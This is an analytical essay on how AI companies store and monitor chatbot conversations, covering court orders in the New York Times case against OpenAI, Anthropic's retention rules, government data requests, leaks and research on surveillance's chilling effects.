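Anthropic's policy does not specify whether a flag from a first, imprecise check alone triggers the two-year retention period. If only conversations flagged by both checks in the earlier two-stage example counted, the archive would gain 1,355 conversations a day, 37% of them harmless.

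Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation's score for up to five years after deleting the text. Without the text, nobody can check whether the score was right. A wrong score matters little if Anthropic uses it only for statistics, but it could hurt an innocent user if Anthropic counts it against their account years later.

### How a court overrode ChatGPT's delete button

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles. The newspaper wanted to use evidence from users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces those articles. Other news organisations brought similar cases, which the federal court in Manhattan handles together.

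In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its conversations, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI was reluctant, citing privacy laws and users' wishes. By May it still had not told her whether it would take such steps without an order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users or privacy laws required it to delete.

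The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or the education plan. Customers with zero retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

OpenAI asked District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order, and he refused in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible, but people also delete chats about their health, marriage or job. The order kept all of these deleted chats to preserve whatever share was evidence.

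OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. As of its October update, the company still held some user data from April to September 2025, stored separately where only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025 may therefore have been kept far longer than the promised 30 days.

The court next had to decide how much the publishers could see of a sample of 20 million conversations, drawn from the tens of billions OpenAI had and stripped of identifying details. OpenAI proposed searching the sample and handing over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. In December she declined to reconsider, because OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk when the chats were de-identified and covered by a protective order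 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026)).

The publishers had reason to object to OpenAI choosing the search terms, because OpenAI could miss evidence against itself and they would have no way to count how often ChatGPT did not copy their work. OpenAI's privacy concern was also reasonable, because de-identification can't remove everything people reveal about themselves in a long conversation, and none of the users in the sample was a party to the case.

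In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In a motion for sanctions on 9 July, the publishers suing OpenAI alleged that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, some of them after the preservation order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also alleged that it had replaced millions of the logs they requested and redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". They asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that Wang told the parties to propose a timetable for their responses. In early November the publishers were still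 waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling that can settle all or part of a case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

If the publishers win their motion, the court will penalize OpenAI for deleting chats, including some that users had probably asked it to delete. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has a legal reason to store more data than it promises in its privacy policy.

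### Fable 5's compulsory retention

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required every customer to let it store prompts and replies for 30 days. Consumers noticed no difference because Anthropic already stored their conversations. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode businesses' existing zero-retention contracts whenever they used the new models, and they could not opt out.

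Anthropic promised its staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in controlled cases, such as when a conversation was flagged, and a log they could not alter would record each access. After 30 days, Anthropic would delete everything except flagged conversations and those it was legally required to keep. It also said it would not use the data to train new models.

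These limits did not satisfy customers whose own rules forbid sharing certain information with outsiders. A law firm may not be allowed to store a client's privileged documents with Anthropic for 30 days, even if nobody reads them. Evaluators had a similar objection. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation would not expose its private puzzles to the retention rule, but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Other evaluators withheld proprietary prompts. Because Anthropic considered the model risky enough to monitor for misuse, outsiders had a harder time evaluating it.

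Anthropic had expected its data retention rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted by Channel Insider. In August, OpenAI announced a competing approach called Private Safety Processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Large companies pushed back against Anthropic's rule, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, and Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

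Both systems keep the logs but stop the AI company's staff from reading them. Under Anthropic's version, a bank can store its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems examine a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen logins. If they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor replies, and the bank's security team investigates. Anthropic doesn't use the conversations to train models or classifiers.

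OpenAI's version can also run on storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers with keys that only the customer has. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. OpenAI can act against the account on that basis, without having read the text that caused the alert. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant conversations.

Private storage makes it harder for the AI company to learn from its mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who reads a flag can confirm real misuse and dismiss false positives, but under its new system that person works for the customer. If the customer's team dismisses 95 of 100 alerts and doesn't report this, Anthropic can't calculate the classifier's precision or retrain it on the errors. The system also depends on the customer wanting to stop the misuse. It works well against a stolen login,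 but not when the customer is the attacker, because the customer receives the warning.

The change was only partial. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Eligible organisations can use these models with zero retention for their own internal applications until they move to the new system, which became available as a public beta in November. Anthropic can withdraw this temporary option if someone misuses it, and classifiers still check each request in real time. Consumers have no equivalent, so someone who asks Claude about a medical problem at home cannot hold the keys to that conversation, as a bank can for its employees' conversations.

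### Government demands

Police and other agencies can demand stored data from AI companies. OpenAI reports two kinds of demand besides emergency requests. Agencies use non-content requests, such as subpoenas, to seek names, email addresses or payment records, and content requests, such as search warrants, to seek conversations.

| Requests to OpenAI | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
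| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the first half of 2026, content requests almost doubled from the previous half-year, and the other two kinds nearly tripled. The totals don't show how much of the increase came from more users, more crime or more investigators thinking to request the data.

OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests, 146 of 224 non-content requests and one of ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. The content disclosures covered 84 accounts, compared with 17 in the same months of 2024. These figures exclude US national security requests, which the law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

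Anthropic received far fewer demands. Its *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists 2 content requests, 20 non-content requests, no emergency requests and 7 preservation requests, which covered 29 accounts. Under US law, an agency can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency seeks the warrant or subpoena needed to obtain it. An investigator can therefore stop a deletion before a judge has approved access to the conversations.

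Government demands for content have so far affected very few people. OpenAI's disclosures in the second half of 2025 concerned 84 accounts, whereas a court in one copyright case ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations. Most users' chats are more likely to leave the company through a lawsuit that doesn't involve them than through a government demand, though the recipients get them without names.

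### What chats can prove in court

Conversations with a chatbot generally don't have the legal protection that covers talks with a lawyer, doctor or therapist, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). A lawyer can usually refuse to reveal what a client said, but OpenAI cannot claim that privilege for its users, however personal the subject.

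A Washington Post review found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years. The real number is probably higher, since much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public. In one case, a teenager sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to addiction and mental health problems. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a message asking what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His side settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. One of his lawyers said the messages had not affected the outcome. The lawyer added that a 15-year-old may tell a chatbot things he would not tell a therapist, without realising that they could end up in an expert's report.

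OpenAI also accepts civil requests for user data, and it promises to tell users before it discloses anything, where this is legally possible and appropriate (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic makes a similar promise about government requests, except in an emergency or where the law forbids notice. Notice gives a user the chance to object in court. It is less useful when the police search the user's phone, because they can find conversations there without asking the AI company.

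### Bankruptcy and leaks

A privacy policy can also fail to protect users when the company behind it collapses. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and its users' chats were among the assets it could sell. Forty-two attorneys general of US states and territories objected to the sale of the chats, TechSpot reported in November in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

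In early December, a buyer won Character.AI's platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI announced that the service would keep running and that user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Conversations in which adults had confided in a companion would therefore pass to a company they had not chosen. Character.AI also faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, and a company being sued may have to preserve relevant chats that it would otherwise have deleted.

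Stored conversations can also leak without a sale or a court order. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a software bug that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations in March 2023. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with over a million log entries that included chat histories. Flagged material is especially sensitive, as became clear when the Vancouver schools gave reporters access to thousands of unredacted student documents.

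The longer a conversation is stored, the more likely it is to leak. Suppose an archive has a 1% chance of leaking in any year. A conversation stored for 30 days would have about a 0.08% chance of leaking, one stored for two years a 2.0% chance, and a safety score stored for seven years a 6.8% chance. A leaked list of people whom software had linked to violence or child abuse could ruin lives even if most of the flags were wrong.

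### What each remedy costs in detection

Deleting conversations sooner protects users against leaks, courts and bankruptcies. But a detector can connect two conversations only if the first is still stored when the second takes place. If an attacker's two revealing questions are equally likely to be any number of days apart up to 90, a company that stores conversations for 30 days can connect them in a third of cases, and one that stores them for seven days in about 8%. A short retention period could also hurt banned users, unless the company keeps the disputed text until the deadline to appeal has passed.

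Restricting employees' access to conversations barely reduces detection, because automated systems can still examine everything. Anthropic limits access to approved reviewers and keeps a permanent log of it, which should deter employees from browsing private chats. But these controls don't limit what a court can demand. OpenAI, for example, had to preserve ChatGPT data even though it kept that data in a separate, locked system.

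Encryption with keys that the customer holds gives stronger protection, since a company that can't read a conversation can't hand over readable text. A court would have to ask the customer instead. The text must still be readable while the detector checks it, so customers have to trust that this stage is secure. Detection also becomes weaker, because the provider's own reviewers can't read the conversations and the provider loses much of its evidence about errors. This loss would be greater for individuals than for banks, because a person at home has no security team to investigate an alert.

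Software on the user's device could check messages without storing them centrally, although the company would still receive any message sent to a large model on its servers. Device checks could let the company avoid storing harmless text, but they could not link several accounts, and an attacker could take the software apart and test prompts against it in private. They make more sense for models that run entirely on a phone or laptop, because no server receives the conversation.

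Deleting false flags after review would shrink the most sensitive part of the archive at little cost. In the earlier example, a company could keep every flagged conversation for two years, or keep most false flags for only 30 days:

| Rule for flagged conversations | Stored at any time | Harmless | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all for 2 years | 8.0 million | 7.3 million | 657,000 |
| Delete after 30 days if a person clears them | 957,000 | 300,000 | 657,000 |
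| Delete after 30 days if an independent second check clears them | 1.28 million | 650,000 | 626,000 |

The middle row assumes reviewers who never make mistakes. At five minutes per flag, they would need about 900 hours a day. Although the rule is meant to protect privacy, they would have to read the conversations of thousands of innocent people. The automated check in the last row avoids this, but it wrongly clears 45 of the 900 true flags each day. Both rules also discard cleared conversations that might have been judged differently alongside a later one, such as the courthouse user's first questions.

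Cleared flags are also the best evidence of what a detector gets wrong, and a company that deleted them all would lose the examples it needs to retrain the detector. Keeping a random 1% of them for two years, with names removed, would add about 73,000 conversations to the archive in the middle row, which is plenty for finding common errors. The company could delete the safety scores of the rest along with the text, so that a corrected mistake would not stay on a user's record for seven years.

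## Whether monitoring changes what people ask

People may avoid asking some questions if they know that a company may store their conversations, read them or report them to the police. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they think somebody is watching. The effect is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record, so researchers look for changes in behaviour after people learn about surveillance. They had an unusually good opportunity in June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described the agency's vast collection of internet users' data.

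### Wikipedia after Snowden

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) counted more than 81 million views of 48 English Wikipedia articles between January 2012 and August 2014. The topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", came from a list of terrorism keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. Since that could simply be part of a longer decline, Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

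views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the disclosures + error

Here "after" is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the earlier trend, c is the immediate change and d is the change in trend. A chilling effect would make c negative, and a growing one would make d negative too.

Penney reported results with and without the article on Hamas, which had about 72,000 views in a normal month but 1.2 million in July 2014, during a war in Gaza. Without that article, views dropped at once by about 694,000, or 24%, and went from rising by 41,000 a month to falling by 26,000 a month. But views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by about 15% at the same time, so only nine or ten percentage points of the fall were specific to these articles.

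Readers might also have lost interest in security news. To check, Penney looked at articles on domestic security agencies, which should lose readers if interest fades but are unlikely to make anyone fear being watched. Views of the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles fell by 26%. Excluding two articles with extreme spikes, views of the security agency articles fell by 19%, which was not statistically significant. After Penney corrected for similarity between neighbouring months, the drops were 25% and 7%. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, fell by only 2%.

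In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, a chapter of a later book, Penney wrote that the threat of surveillance had affected "tens of millions of people, maybe more". The study counted page views rather than people, and its model implies about 18 million fewer views over 15 months. The claim can therefore be true only if the effect reached far beyond these articles.

### The dispute over the timing

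The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used Penney's findings in a lawsuit against the NSA. It needed evidence of harm because the Supreme Court had dismissed an earlier challenge in 2013, calling the plaintiffs' fears of surveillance too speculative. The Justice Department hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine the study.

Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013. Without the Hamas article, total views peaked in April, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing. Views also tended to dip in summer, and six of the 15 months after the disclosures were summer months, compared with three of the 17 before. Penney's model did not account for the bombing or the season. When Salzberg moved the model's turning point to April or May, the reversal was still statistically significant, so significance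 alone can't show that the disclosures caused it.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, tested which turning point best predicted views in months left out of the calculation. June did better than March, April or May in 46 of 48 comparisons, including those without the two articles Salzberg had linked to Boston. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, replied that views had already begun to fall in May, so an event in June could not have caused the decline. The better fit for June doesn't answer this objection, because a burst of interest in April that had faded by June could produce the same result.

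The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Penney's original data ended in August 2014, and the study left open whether the effect continued. Salzberg found that from 2015 to 2018 the typical article often had more views than in June 2013. Penney objected that only the later counts included mobile phones, but Salzberg reported similar levels even after correcting for this. The keyword list also dated from 2011 and included al-Qaeda but not Islamic State, whose article averaged over 600,000 views a month from July 2015. Some readers may well have avoided these articles in the summer of 2013, but we can't tell how many from the data.

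### Google searches in eleven countries

Alex Marthews, a privacy campaigner, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, had already studied Google searches. Their abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, describes data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Raters judged each term's sensitivity, including whether it might get someone into trouble with the government or embarrass them in front of a friend. According to Priceonomics, the list combined Homeland Security's keywords with about 50 fairly neutral terms.

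The ratings help separate fear from fading interest. If people were just searching less, searches for sensitive and neutral terms should have fallen alike. But the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government were often about terrorism, so searches for them were also the most likely to be affected by news of the Boston bombing. Data from other countries help with this problem because the bombing was mainly an American story.

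Accounts of the study differ on those countries. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) reported a small fall in the United States and none elsewhere, while Strategic Study India (2016) reported that people abroad had also become reluctant to search for terms such as "dirty bomb". Priceonomics reported that searches on personally sensitive subjects, such as gender reassignment, fell abroad but not in the United States. The paper went through several versions, which may explain the differences.

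The estimated fall in searches was modest. The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) reports 5% for sensitive terms, and one version of the paper reports roughly 10% for terms likely to cause trouble with the government. StatsChat called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration". According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, searches returned to normal after a few months. In *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014), Tucker noted that there were many reasons to expect no change, such as a lack of public interest in the disclosures.

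### What people say they would do

An experiment can avoid the problem of other news by randomly choosing who is reminded of surveillance. Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University did this in a study published in 2016, then asked participants whether they would voice an opinion online about a news story. Reason (2016) reported that people who thought their views were in the minority were less willing to comment, as were people who thought they agreed with the majority but considered surveillance necessary. Stoycheff argued in Slate (2016) that surveillance suppresses the ideas of people on the fringes of society and amplifies mainstream ones.

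The study measured willingness to speak in public, where other users can disapprove. A question to a chatbot has no such audience, so fear of standing out should matter less, and fear of the company or the police may matter more.

Surveys also find that people expect to hold back. For *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users about hypothetical situations. A noteworthy share said government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain subjects, Penney explained in Slate's *Whose Speech Is Chilled by Surveillance?* (2017). In a survey reported by Strategic Study India, 13% said they had actually avoided certain terms online.

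These answers may not predict behaviour. Before counting Wikipedia views, Penney asked 415 people to rate, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average was 2.62, slightly closer to unlikely than likely. A 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, which Penney also discusses, found little sign that the risk of embarrassing exposure online changed what participants did. Hermstrüwer and Dickert cautioned that people who agreed to be exposed may already have been inclined to conform.

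### From search terms to conversations

The effect on chatbot use could be larger or smaller than on Wikipedia. It could be larger because a ChatGPT or Claude account is often linked to a name, a payment card and months of earlier conversations, whereas anyone can read Wikipedia without logging in. A flagged conversation may also stay on file for years. The effect could be smaller because a chatbot answers a person's exact question at any hour, and some people find it easier to confide in than a doctor or a friend.

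The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Before they write something, students in Lawrence, Kansas, ask each other whether their school's software will flag it. The woman in Florida whom Anthropic reported to the police had used Claude like a diary. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in ChatGPT, which suggests that many users confide in it, but the estimate can't measure how many others decided not to.

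Some researchers expect people to keep disclosing even when they know about monitoring. Studies of the "privacy paradox", which Penney reviews, find that people who say they worry about privacy often act as if they don't. *The Role of Digital Communication Needs and Norms for Dataveillance-Related Self-Inhibition* (Daoust-Braun, Festic and Latzer, 2026) examines one possible reason. People may have practical needs that only online services meet, and others may expect them to be online. These pressures could outweigh their fear of data collection.

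Users' openness is weak evidence that they don't mind monitoring unless they know who can read their messages. Someone who has never heard that employees review flagged conversations has no reason to hold back, but may become much more careful if a report to the police makes the news.

### A study that could measure the effect

A good test would give people a chatbot for several weeks and randomly assign them different notices. One group would see no special notice. Another would learn that software checks every message, and a third that employees may read flagged conversations and report users to the police. A fourth could learn how long the company stores flagged text. The researchers would then compare how often each group asked about health, legal trouble or mental illness, instead of asking people to predict their own behavior. Afterwards they would check who remembered the notice and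 who had taken a question elsewhere.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 5% of users normally raise a sensitive subject and a notice cuts this to 4.5%. Researchers would need about 28,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 1 user in 10,000 engages in misuse, they would need about 15 million people in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 10% fall. An AI company could therefore measure the effect on harmless users much more easily than the effect on attackers. The study would also need safeguards for participants in crisis, since a notice might stop somebody from seeking help.

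OpenAI could run a second test, similar to Penney's, by comparing the number of sensitive conversations before and after 30 October 2026, when it announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals in three months. Daily counts would show whether a fall began before the announcement, which Penney's monthly data could not show. Countries where the story received little coverage could serve as a control. Conversations about violence would be a poor measure because OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT says about violence on the same day. Questions about debt, divorce or illness would be better.

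### When deterrence is the aim

A company may want its monitoring to deter some people. If a fraudster gives up because Anthropic might close the account, the monitoring notice has worked without anyone reading a message. Deterrence can also stop misuse that a detector would have missed.

But because misuse is rare, deterrence can also stop far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. In the first worked example, 1,000 of 10 million conversations are misuse. Suppose a notice prevents half of the misuse and 1% of the harmless conversations. It stops 500 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, a ratio of 200 harmless conversations to each harmful one. If it prevents only 0.01% of harmless conversations, the ratio falls to two to one.

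Whether 200 to one is acceptable depends on what those people lose. A student who looks up a chemical reaction in a textbook instead loses a few minutes, but someone who stops confiding violent or suicidal thoughts may lose a chance to get help. Because the company took no action against any of these people, they have nothing to appeal and aren't counted in its false-positive rate.

Attackers can switch to an unmonitored model, so deterrence is most useful where the monitored model offers something that others lack. Anthropic believes Fable 5 offers this in advanced biology. An attacker who wants help with a threatening letter or a simple scam loses little by switching.

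### How self-censorship distorts flag counts

Changes in what people ask also change the number of flags. In the worked example, the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows what happens to its counts if users react to monitoring in different ways:

| Users' reaction | True flags | False flags | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 | 8.3% |
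| Harmless users avoid half of the questions that trigger false flags | 900 | 5,000 | 5,900 | 15.3% |
| A fifth of harmless conversations move elsewhere | 900 | 7,999 | 8,899 | 10.1% |
| Misusers reword, halving recall | 450 | 9,999 | 10,449 | 4.3% |
| Half of misusers move to another model | 450 | 9,999 | 10,449 | 4.3% |
| Half of misusers stop | 450 | 9,999 | 10,449 | 4.3% |

Flags fall most, by 46%, when harmless people censor themselves and misuse stays the same. The detector's precision also nearly doubles, so a company that looked only at these figures could conclude that its safeguards had improved. When half of the misusers stop, flags fall by only 4%, which ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide.

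The last three rows have identical counts, although only the last describes less misuse overall. In the fourth row, misuse continues on the same service but the detector misses more of it, and in the fifth, misuse continues elsewhere.

Wary users can also cause more false flags. Someone who worries that a question looks suspicious may say it is for a novel or a friend, but attackers say the same things. If the detector has learned to associate such phrases with misuse, it could flag harmless people who use them to avoid suspicion.

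A company can tell some of these cases apart. If flags and harmless questions about illness or the law both decline, self-censorship is a likely cause, and a system such as Clio could track those topics without identifying anyone. If reviewers find more misuse among conversations the detector did not flag, misusers have probably changed their wording, though reviewers would need a very large sample to measure this reliably. To learn whether other misusers have stopped or gone elsewhere, the company would need evidence from outside its service, such as other providers' records or the scam messages that banks collect from victims. Even that evidence would reveal little about someone who now runs a model on a home computer and has not yet harmed anybody.
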